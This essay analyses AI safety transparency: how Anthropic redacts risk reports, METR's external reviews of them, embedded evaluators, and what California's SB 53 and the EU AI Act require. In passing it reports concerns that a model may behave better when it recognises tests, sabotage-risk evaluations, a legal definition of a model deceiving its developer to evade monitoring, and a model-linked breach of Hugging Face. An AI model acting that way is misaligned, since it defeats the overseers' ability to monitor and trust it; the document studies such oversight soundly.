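Anthropic's policy lists four reasons for redacting a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, because the reasons "include but are not limited to" these four. All four can be good reasons, but a company could also use any of them to hide a mistake.

Legal obligations include export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other organisations. A company must follow government secrecy rules, but it negotiates its own contracts, so it could promise a business partner confidentiality and later cite that promise as a legal reason for telling the public nothing. Its explanation would therefore be more useful if the company stated whether the obligation comes from a law or a contract.

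Intellectual property is a broader category, since Anthropic includes both trade secrets and "other confidential business information" in it. The same fact can help a competitor and reveal a danger. For example, knowing how much computing power was used to train a model helps rivals estimate its cost and safety researchers estimate its abilities. Some secrecy may have little to do with competition. Belfield notes that companies often call their training data commercially sensitive, while others allege that openness could expose copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits.

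Attackers could use the exact rules of a filter or a full list of security measures, so public safety is a good reason to withhold them. But a company with weak defences can make the same argument even more strongly, because attackers would gain more from the details. Only someone who has seen those details can tell whether the company is protecting good defences or hiding weak ones.

Privacy justifies removing the names of employees who answered a survey, or of users whose conversations appear as evidence. But a company could also cite privacy to hide who overruled a safety warning. Replacing the name with a job title would usually protect the person and still show who was responsible. A chief executive's title would identify them, but someone with that much power has a weaker claim to anonymity.

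### Matching information to audiences

In his paper, Belfield considers what a company could disclose before it trains a new frontier model. For most kinds of information, he sets out a public benefit and a commercial cost and says someone must weigh them. He is more definite about information that could help an attacker if published.

| Information | Benefit of publishing it | Reason for caution | Belfield's suggested audience |
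|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Schools, job centres and others can prepare | Rivals could change their own release plans | Depends on the balance |
| Computing power | Better predictions of the model's ability and energy use | Reveals costs to rivals | Depends on the balance |
| Training data | Shows, for example, whether the model will learn from biological sequences | A unique dataset can be a competitive advantage | Depends on the balance |
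| Expected ability and nearness to risk thresholds | Lets people compare the prediction with the result | Reveals expected performance to rivals | Depends on the balance |
| Monitoring during training | Reassurance that the company is watching for surprises | Could expose weaknesses in security | The public, with sensitive details removed |
| Location and ownership of the computing cluster | Shows who is responsible for the training | Could attract cyberattacks | The public, or only trusted actors if publication would increase risk |
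| Security measures | Confirms that the company meets its commitments | Could guide an attacker | The public learns whether security is sufficient; trusted actors learn the details |

He also suggests that companies name the teams that will test the model and state how much time and support those teams will have. People could then check after training whether the tests took place as planned.

Belfield is sceptical of some claims that secrecy improves safety. A computing cluster that draws a gigawatt of power makes economic sense only for training frontier models, so its purpose will be fairly obvious, and satellite images can show its power plant. Withholding the location would do little to stop a capable attacker but could make it harder for local people to ask questions.

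Dividing information between audiences also makes some errors harder to spot. A training run's length, computing power, dataset size and expected model ability should be roughly consistent with each other. Belfield points out that a mismatch could prompt further questions. If a company publishes only the expected ability and gives the other figures to a government, only the government can make this comparison.

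He recommends asking companies, researchers and civil society which commercial information is too sensitive to publish. A comment period could do this without revealing secrets, because people can discuss whether training dates should be public without knowing the dates.

### Who learns what about the security of model weights

The table uses the example of a company that claims its security can stop criminals from stealing a model's weights. It combines Belfield's proposals for what to disclose to the public and the government with Anthropic's rules for sharing risk reports with employees and reviewers.

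| Audience | What it learns | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether the company believes it meets its security standard | Compare the claim with the company's published plan |
| Employees with ordinary clearance | The company's assessment, with a few details removed | Notice claims that don't match their daily work |
| At least 200 employees | The full assessment | Object if the public version is misleading |
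| External reviewer | The full assessment, apart from anything the company has a legal reason to withhold, and answers to some questions | Say publicly whether the evidence supports the claim |
| Home government | The company's level on RAND's five-level scale, and its physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures | Judge the measures against known threats and offer help |

The government has practical uses for the details. Belfield writes that companies may need support to reach RAND's highest security level, which could require stricter staff vetting and tighter control of hardware and software. He also quotes the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which argued that the government can't easily rely on a model unless it knows how well the model resists attack.

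The public gets much less, only the company's opinion of its own security. A company can also make "we meet our standard" true by lowering the standard. When Anthropic relaxed its security standard in May 2025, readers could see the change because the policy listed which attackers the standard covered. If Anthropic had said only that it met its standard, that statement could have stayed the same. A company should therefore tell the public which attackers it is trying to stop, even if it keeps its methods secret.

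### How Anthropic shares a risk report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets out a sequence for each risk report:

1. Staff write the report and collect comments on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
2. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions. Everyone with ordinary clearance receives a version with very few.
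3. If there is a full external review, the reviewer receives the report within one week of the board and the Trust. Anthropic may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights.
4. Anthropic publishes a public version. It discloses that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason.
5. Anthropic asks the external reviewer to publish comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

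Under the policy, the reviewer should consider whether the report has enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, explain any disagreements, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The reviewer also assesses the redactions, including whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are right and whether the missing text matters to any disagreement. The reviewer must keep details such as a model's design, cost and size confidential, but may otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic treated it.

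Under this timetable, the reviewer may not see the final report until the two executives have approved it. The review can then embarrass the company into changing its mind, but the reviewer has no formal power to delay a decision. Anthropic says it is working towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

The 30-day limit is only a request, and reviews have often taken longer. METR published its comments on parts of the February and August 2026 reports more than nine weeks after the end of the month in which each report appeared. The later delay was partly because the comments came out of a much larger investigation. But Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months, so a late review leaves little time for its criticisms to influence the next report.

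Version 3.4 also reduced the internal audience for the full text from all Anthropic employees with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic made this change because the company was growing and some information important to the assessment was highly sensitive. The same version required Anthropic to disclose redactions, which it had already done in its previous risk report.

Two hundred employees reading the full version is still a useful check, since it is difficult to mislead the public when so many colleagues know what was withheld. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But these readers work for the company they would be criticising, and the policy does not specify how Anthropic chooses them.

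### When must an outsider review the report?

Anthropic has to arrange a full external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, leaving someone who reads only the public version unable to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

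The second test sensibly depends on how important the missing information is, not how long it is. Removing one figure could make a report impossible to assess, while removing ten pages about server maintenance might make little difference.

Outsiders can check a nearly complete report themselves, so requiring both conditions reserves scarce reviewers for the cases that need them most. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review, and calls its own approach an experiment.

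But the capability condition is too narrow. A model might be able to help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon without being able to automate AI research. Anthropic could heavily redact its assessment of that model, and the policy would not automatically require an outside review.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to fill this gap by requesting a review of any report or section. This partly answers GovAI researchers' criticism that the policy required independent reviews only under narrow conditions. Anthropic still decides what to redact, which the researchers also objected to.

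Another problem is that Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe its models had crossed it, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an article based on an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold".

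A mistaken assessment could therefore exempt a report from the review most likely to correct it. That did not happen here, because Anthropic had invited METR to investigate anyway. Anthropic has been more open to review than its policy requires, but it could become less open without breaking that policy.

### What the reviews found

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments include the four in the table. METR had access to unpublished material for each of them.

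| Published | Subject | Access | Main disagreement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, written answers and staff interviews | Whether the model could reason towards harmful aims without showing it | Risk is low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions | Whether Anthropic's tests would find hidden problems | Risk is very low but not negligible |
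| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February risk report | Additional unpublished material | Whether an employee survey supported the conclusion | Risk is very low, but the report's evidence is inadequate |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | Private report and extensive internal data | Whether the models had crossed a threshold | Risk was low, but they may have crossed it |

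The October 2025 review led to changes before publication. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic addressed many of these before the final version, which listed three significant and nine minor issues, including some new ones.

METR found that the redactions in that report were small, clearly marked and justified on balance. They mostly concerned how Anthropic trained its models and filtered the training data. METR also asked for a public summary of evidence it had used to judge the models' abilities. Anthropic added one, explaining that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, adjusted for better methods, but it kept the estimate secret.

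The March 2026 report on Opus 4.6 contained five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that publishing any of the redacted passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding, but METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one. It also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that a "public safety" label should have mentioned the company's own security as well. Readers of the public version couldn't have made these small corrections.

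METR was more critical of the evidence about Opus 4.6. It worried that the model might recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them than it would elsewhere. It also thought that a small survey of Anthropic's employees would not reliably detect dangerous new abilities. The model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which made METR more confident that the risk was very low, but no such evidence would exist for an unreleased model.

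The review also revealed a gap in the rules on redaction. Anthropic told METR privately that an automated check of its training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic human review of those environments substantially reduced METR's concern. Anthropic also disclosed problems with one of its sabotage experiments that had probably made the model look more capable than it was. Neither disclosure was in the risk report, so Anthropic had no passage to mark as redacted. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave such information out.

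A company could mark every redaction honestly and still keep an inconvenient fact from the public by never including it in the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he learned a lot from the 186-page August report and found it moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic had not silently omitted the worst information.

In May, METR (2026) challenged the evidence in an Anthropic report, finding that the company had counted a missing response to the employee survey as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate an important field of research.

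Outside criticism prompted Anthropic to plan a correction to that report, and METR also reviewed the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that, even with those changes, the report would not adequately support its conclusion.

Other reviews have covered different subjects or more companies. SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and in October was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. METR stated that no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

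### What happened to the promise of embedded evaluators?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on misalignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

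Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work with other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic, et l'entreprise ne pourra pas les*. Anthropic says it generally tries to share those details, after internal approval, when they matter enough to the assessment. METR keeps the team's work separate even from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

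Under the agreement, Anthropic cannot veto the findings METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two organisations agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Other evaluators have less freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three levels of access:

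| Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Narrow investigations, such as SecureBio's | Anthropic must approve it |
| Extended | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions |
| Employee-like | Access similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, currently for METR only | Similar to extended access |

A favourable limited-access review is less convincing when it needs Anthropic's approval, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights after its current review.

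These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR had proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that they disclose any limits on access.

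Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks to spot dangers early. It accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order changes, and the bank does not choose them. METR can criticise Anthropic, but Anthropic invited it in and could presumably end the arrangement.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* notes that OpenAI has also said it will let third parties evaluate its models, but OpenAI does not appear to have published terms as specific as Anthropic's. OpenAI did allow METR to investigate a serious incident, the Hugging Face breach, but that investigation came before the pledge and covered only one event.

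### Who chooses and pays the reviewers?

Anthropic chooses its external reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Its policy calls for reviewers with relevant expertise and good reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

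The policy's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose income, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. This example does not exclude a reviewer that earns most of its income from AI developers, even though such a reviewer could also be reluctant to lose its largest customers.

METR avoids the most obvious problem by refusing payment for its evaluation work, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them (METR, *Featured Research*). It also asks for donations. In late 2025, METR (2025) wrote that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

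METR still depends on companies for access, so it may be reluctant to offend one it wants to investigate again. The field is also small. METR helped invent safety frameworks, and Karnofsky worked with it on the idea before he joined Anthropic. None of this shows that METR has softened a review, and its criticism of the February risk report is evidence that it hasn't. But Anthropic would face less suspicion if the Trust or a public body chose the reviewers.

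### What can readers infer from a review of secret evidence?

METR's investigation of automated research at Anthropic shows how much can depend on the reviewer's judgement. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing the people who build the models. They concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the true figure.

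METR's best guess was that about 80% of this acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public report also lacks the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which could stop the acceleration from continuing.

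METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it was free to publish its overall conclusions about the risk. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

The 80% figure is therefore best treated as the opinion of well-informed experts, since outsiders can't reproduce the estimate. By contrast, METR said that redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions in the review of Opus 4.6, so readers can examine most of that argument for themselves and disagree with METR on specific points.

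A reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion without finding its report convincing. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. A headline reporting only the agreement would have been true but would have left out that finding.

Criticism from a reviewer that the company chose is usually more informative than praise, because a reviewer that wants to keep its access has little reason to invent a complaint but might be tempted to leave one out. By this reasoning, METR's doubts about whether Anthropic had stayed below its threshold deserve more weight than its agreement that the risk was low, although METR had good access to evidence on both.

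A second reviewer with the same access would make secret evidence more useful to the public. Anthropic's policy lets it give different sections to different reviewers, so a report with several reviewers may still have only one outside opinion on each section. If another team studied the evidence METR saw and independently estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI, Anthropic could publish both figures without revealing the evidence. If the second estimate were 40%, readers would know that the 80% figure depended heavily on who made it.

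## What do laws require developers to publish, and what to file in confidence?

California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and file a few other documents in confidence. In the European Union, developers must give the regulator the full documents, but the public may get only summaries.

The table's California column follows the text of Senate Bill 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The European column combines the binding AI Act with the voluntary Code of Practice.

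| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| **What the public sees** | The framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
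| **What the authority sees** | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use, and incident reports | The full framework, a full report on each model, and incident reports |
| **Permitted redactions** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and anything another law protects | From the public summaries: details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
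| **Updates** | Yearly review; material changes published with a justification within 30 days | Yearly assessment; each update carries a change log |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What California makes public

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards for models that may be dangerous, its use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks from models it uses internally.

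A developer can describe an approach without giving a number or a firm rule. For example, a company would arguably comply on outside assessors by writing that it decides case by case whether to hire them. An earlier, stricter version of the bill required a protocol that described the developer's testing procedures, among other things, "in specific detail", according to the bill digests on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers removed that phrase before they passed the bill.

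The result resembles Karnofsky's suggestion that lawmakers should make companies publish their practices but leave the details to the companies. California still has to decide how much detail it should expect as it puts SB 53 into effect, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026). They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policies, with companies designing their own practices and the government checking their claims.

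Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, on or before the day they release it. In the report, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, and a covered developer that did the same today would break the law unless it published the information elsewhere.

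### Explaining a change

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This improves on the voluntary system, under which xAI could revise its framework repeatedly without publishing an account of the changes.

The 30 days run from the change, so nobody outside the company gets a chance to object before it takes effect. A company could loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model under the new rule the next day, and explain the change on 31 March. The statute also doesn't define "material". It requires a justification but not a list of changes, so one general reason might be enough for a rewrite that dropped a dozen promises.

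xAI's framework of June 2026 would be a useful test, because xAI dropped its limit on restricted questions without giving a reason. If that change was material, the law seems to have required a justification, although a sentence about adopting the European format might have been enough.

### The redacted text that nobody has to read

SB 53 permits only redactions that are "necessary" for one of the purposes in the table. Unlike the reasons in Anthropic's own policy, these purposes are a closed list, which does not include contracts with business partners or general business confidentiality. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the removed text for five years.

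The statute does not require the developer to send that text to anyone, nor does it let the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential filings, demand it. The five-year rule therefore mostly preserves evidence in case the state's Attorney General investigates. It could still discourage dishonest redactions, because a court might eventually read the text.

Getting documents through an investigation can be slow, however. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), quoting the news site CyberScoop, reports the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The dispute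 is about security incidents, not a redacted framework, but it shows the disadvantage an authority faces when it has to seek documents after something has gone wrong.

### What the state receives in confidence

A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and SB 53 requires no transparency report during that time. The confidential filings partly fill this gap. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can choose a different "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

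These summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Some secrecy is sensible, since a summary might describe how a model evaded the company's controls. But the law requires the office to review reports of serious incidents and doesn't require it to review the summaries. The office's yearly public report, which starts in 2027, needs to cover only incidents. The law therefore gives the public no way to find out whether a particular company filed its summary or whether anyone at the office read it.

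Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks. Developers may not punish them for telling the Attorney General about a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and give monthly updates to the person who raised them. These employees are among the few people likely to know what a redaction hides, so they may be a better check on redactions than the Office of Emergency Services.

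### The breach that OpenAI did not have to report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

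The statute defines four kinds of critical incident. In a legal commentary, LawAI concluded that three of them do not fit the breach, because two require death or bodily injury and the third requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI thought the breach might meet some of these conditions but considered it doubtful that the definition applied.

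While revising the bill, lawmakers narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm. This spares companies from reporting minor problems, but the state may not hear about a near miss that could warn it of a worse accident.

The public learned about the breach anyway because both companies disclosed it. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to KQED. OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate, but they agreed to examine only 18 days of activity and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A legal duty to report could have required OpenAI to disclose information it preferred to leave out.

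OpenAI has since asked California for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

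### What Europe sends to its regulator

Developers that have signed the EU Code of Practice disclose much more to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They give the office unredacted access to their framework within five business days of adopting it. By the time a covered model goes on the market, they normally also have to file a report on its risks, tests and safeguards. They can redact that report only where national security law requires it.

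METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what compliance might look like for an imaginary developer and marks which provisions come from the Code and which from SB 53. The developer repeats its full risk assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It may skip this for a model that has not changed since the last report to the AI Office, that will be replaced by a more capable model within a month, or that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, another model.

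The exception for unchanged models gives AI developers much of what they asked for in their comments on a draft of the Code. The six-month interval still limits how long a developer can rely on an old assessment of a model that keeps changing.

The public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a company could decide that the AI Office's scrutiny is enough and publish very little. In practice, California's SB 53 limits this freedom, because Europeans can also read the frameworks that companies publish on their websites for Californians. But SB 53 gives California's officials no right to see the documents that the AI Office holds.

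The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate models itself. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond, so the first three and a half months are too short to show how strict the Commission will be.

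### Audits and the newer state laws

New York and Illinois have followed California with laws on the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. A dedicated office might be more likely than an emergency agency with many other responsibilities to read what companies send it.

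Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53, recorded by CalMatters, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, then sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing. The public would have had no right to see the summary.

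Lawmakers dropped the audit requirement before passing SB 53, and California addressed AI auditors in separate laws in 2026. Audits would make the confidential tier more useful, because an expert would have to look at the evidence. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own plan will readily approve a company whose plan requires almost nothing, so such audits work best alongside a rule on what the plan must contain.

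### Is there room for a draft?

SB 53 has no separate category for drafts. A large developer must publish a framework that applies to its frontier models, and must comply with it. xAI's first draft would probably not qualify today, because it covered only future models and used letters as placeholders for its limits.

The law still lets a developer describe a rough approach, revise it as often as it likes and publish its reasons for each material change. Unlike a voluntary staged disclosure, each version binds the company until the next one replaces it.

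A company could also publish a voluntary draft alongside the framework the law requires and ask for comments. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a clearly labelled draft should carry little legal risk.

The European Code is slightly more explicit about unfinished work. METR quotes it as requiring a framework to contain a high-level description of "implemented and planned processes and measures", so a developer can include a safeguard it has yet to build. The Code also requires the framework as a whole to be "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A company would find it hard to meet that standard with a plan that was openly experimental throughout.

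Neither regime makes companies consult the public about their frameworks. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider input from academics, industry and the open-source community when it recommends changes to the law's main definitions each year. This gives outsiders some influence over which companies the law covers, but not over what those companies commit to in their frameworks.

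### Does liability reward vague plans?

SB 53 allows a penalty when a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test them "regularly". If both go three months and three days between tests, only the first has broken its framework.

In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of tests three days after its deadline. Its policy was voluntary, so it could admit this without legal risk. If a large developer reported the same lapse under its SB 53 framework today, it would give the Attorney General evidence of a violation. Liability may therefore discourage companies from admitting small failures as well as from setting firm deadlines.

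The fine alone is unlikely to have much effect. Its size depends on how serious the violation is, so a three-day delay would probably cost little. The maximum of $1 million, which lawmakers reduced from $10 million, is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. Companies may worry more about bad publicity, or about giving evidence to people who want to sue them under other laws.

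Anthropic's response to SB 53 fits the theory fairly well. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic can therefore make ambitious promises in the voluntary policy while accepting legal responsibility mainly for the compliance framework.

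In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, the company openly dropped its general promise to pause development. But it made the change in its voluntary policy, which it treats as separate from its legal obligations, so the law probably would not have required any explanation.

A company may also have more innocent reasons for having two documents. The Responsible Scaling Policy is older than SB 53, and the laws define risks in their own terms. A company might also reasonably want to discuss new ideas without having lawyers check every sentence. Still, METR's example combines European requirements, Californian requirements and additional good practices in one text, which suggests that keeping them apart is a choice, and OpenAI has made a similar one.

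The separation may also offer less protection than it appears. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's voluntary policy seems to fit that description, whatever the company calls it, and a court could conclude that Anthropic must comply with both documents. The ban on misleading statements about risk management applies to the voluntary policy either way.

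Liability may have made vague wording more useful to companies, but the history of these plans suggests that it did not cause most of the vagueness. Before SB 53 became law, Google DeepMind wrote "aim" instead of "commit" in 2024, and xAI changed "would" to "may" in August 2025. Companies already valued their freedom to change course. Frameworks have since become fuller, although xAI's now gives readers fewer figures to check.

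The first alleged breach of SB 53 illustrates this. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), an article on a little-known website, reports a claim that OpenAI did not follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that instead of admitting a mistake, "it looks like OpenAI is saying that the criteria was ambiguous". This is a critic's account of OpenAI's defence, and no court appears to have ruled on the claim. If the account is accurate, unclear wording became a possible legal defence within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, so it could not have chosen the wording with the finished law in mind.

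California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that a vague framework offers limited protection. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law. The second claim could include a breach of SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers conduct that other laws prohibit, but news reports do not describe it that way.

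California accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It calls the Hugging Face attack an "entirely foreseeable" result of that choice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also calls OpenAI's public safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The court has not yet tested any of the allegations.

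The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That looks small, although the total would depend on how the court counts violations. The state is also asking for a court order that would force OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct, two remedies that SB 53's own penalty clause does not offer.

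If California wins, a company could face serious consequences for unsafe conduct even if it had promised very little in its framework. Broad reassurances would also become riskier, since a statement such as "we test under strict controls" can mislead people without containing a measurable commitment. Companies might respond by publishing more exact descriptions, or by saying less outside the documents the law requires.

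Lawmakers can discourage vague plans more directly by setting a minimum standard for the plans themselves. The European Code attempts this with its "state-of-the-art" requirement, and the AI Office can compare a company's full framework with those of other companies. SB 53's weaker equivalent is a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant" document. The Attorney General could argue that a framework with no usable thresholds does not describe how the company defines its thresholds. California's original requirement for "specific detail" would have made that argument much easier to win.

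## Can stages and tiers together settle the dispute?

Staging and tiering address different objections to a thorough public plan. Staging gives a developer time to work out a safeguard, while tiering limits who can read about a safeguard that would stop working if attackers knew about it. Neither can replace the other, because a confidential annex can't contain an analysis that nobody has done, and a later deadline doesn't make the rules of a weapons filter safe to publish.

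Google DeepMind's misalignment thresholds were still "illustrative" in September 2025, so showing a regulator the full file would not have made them definite. By contrast, another year of work might improve Anthropic's decoy model weights, but publishing the details would still help intruders. A company can, however, describe a security flaw after repairing it, so a redaction can sometimes have an end date.

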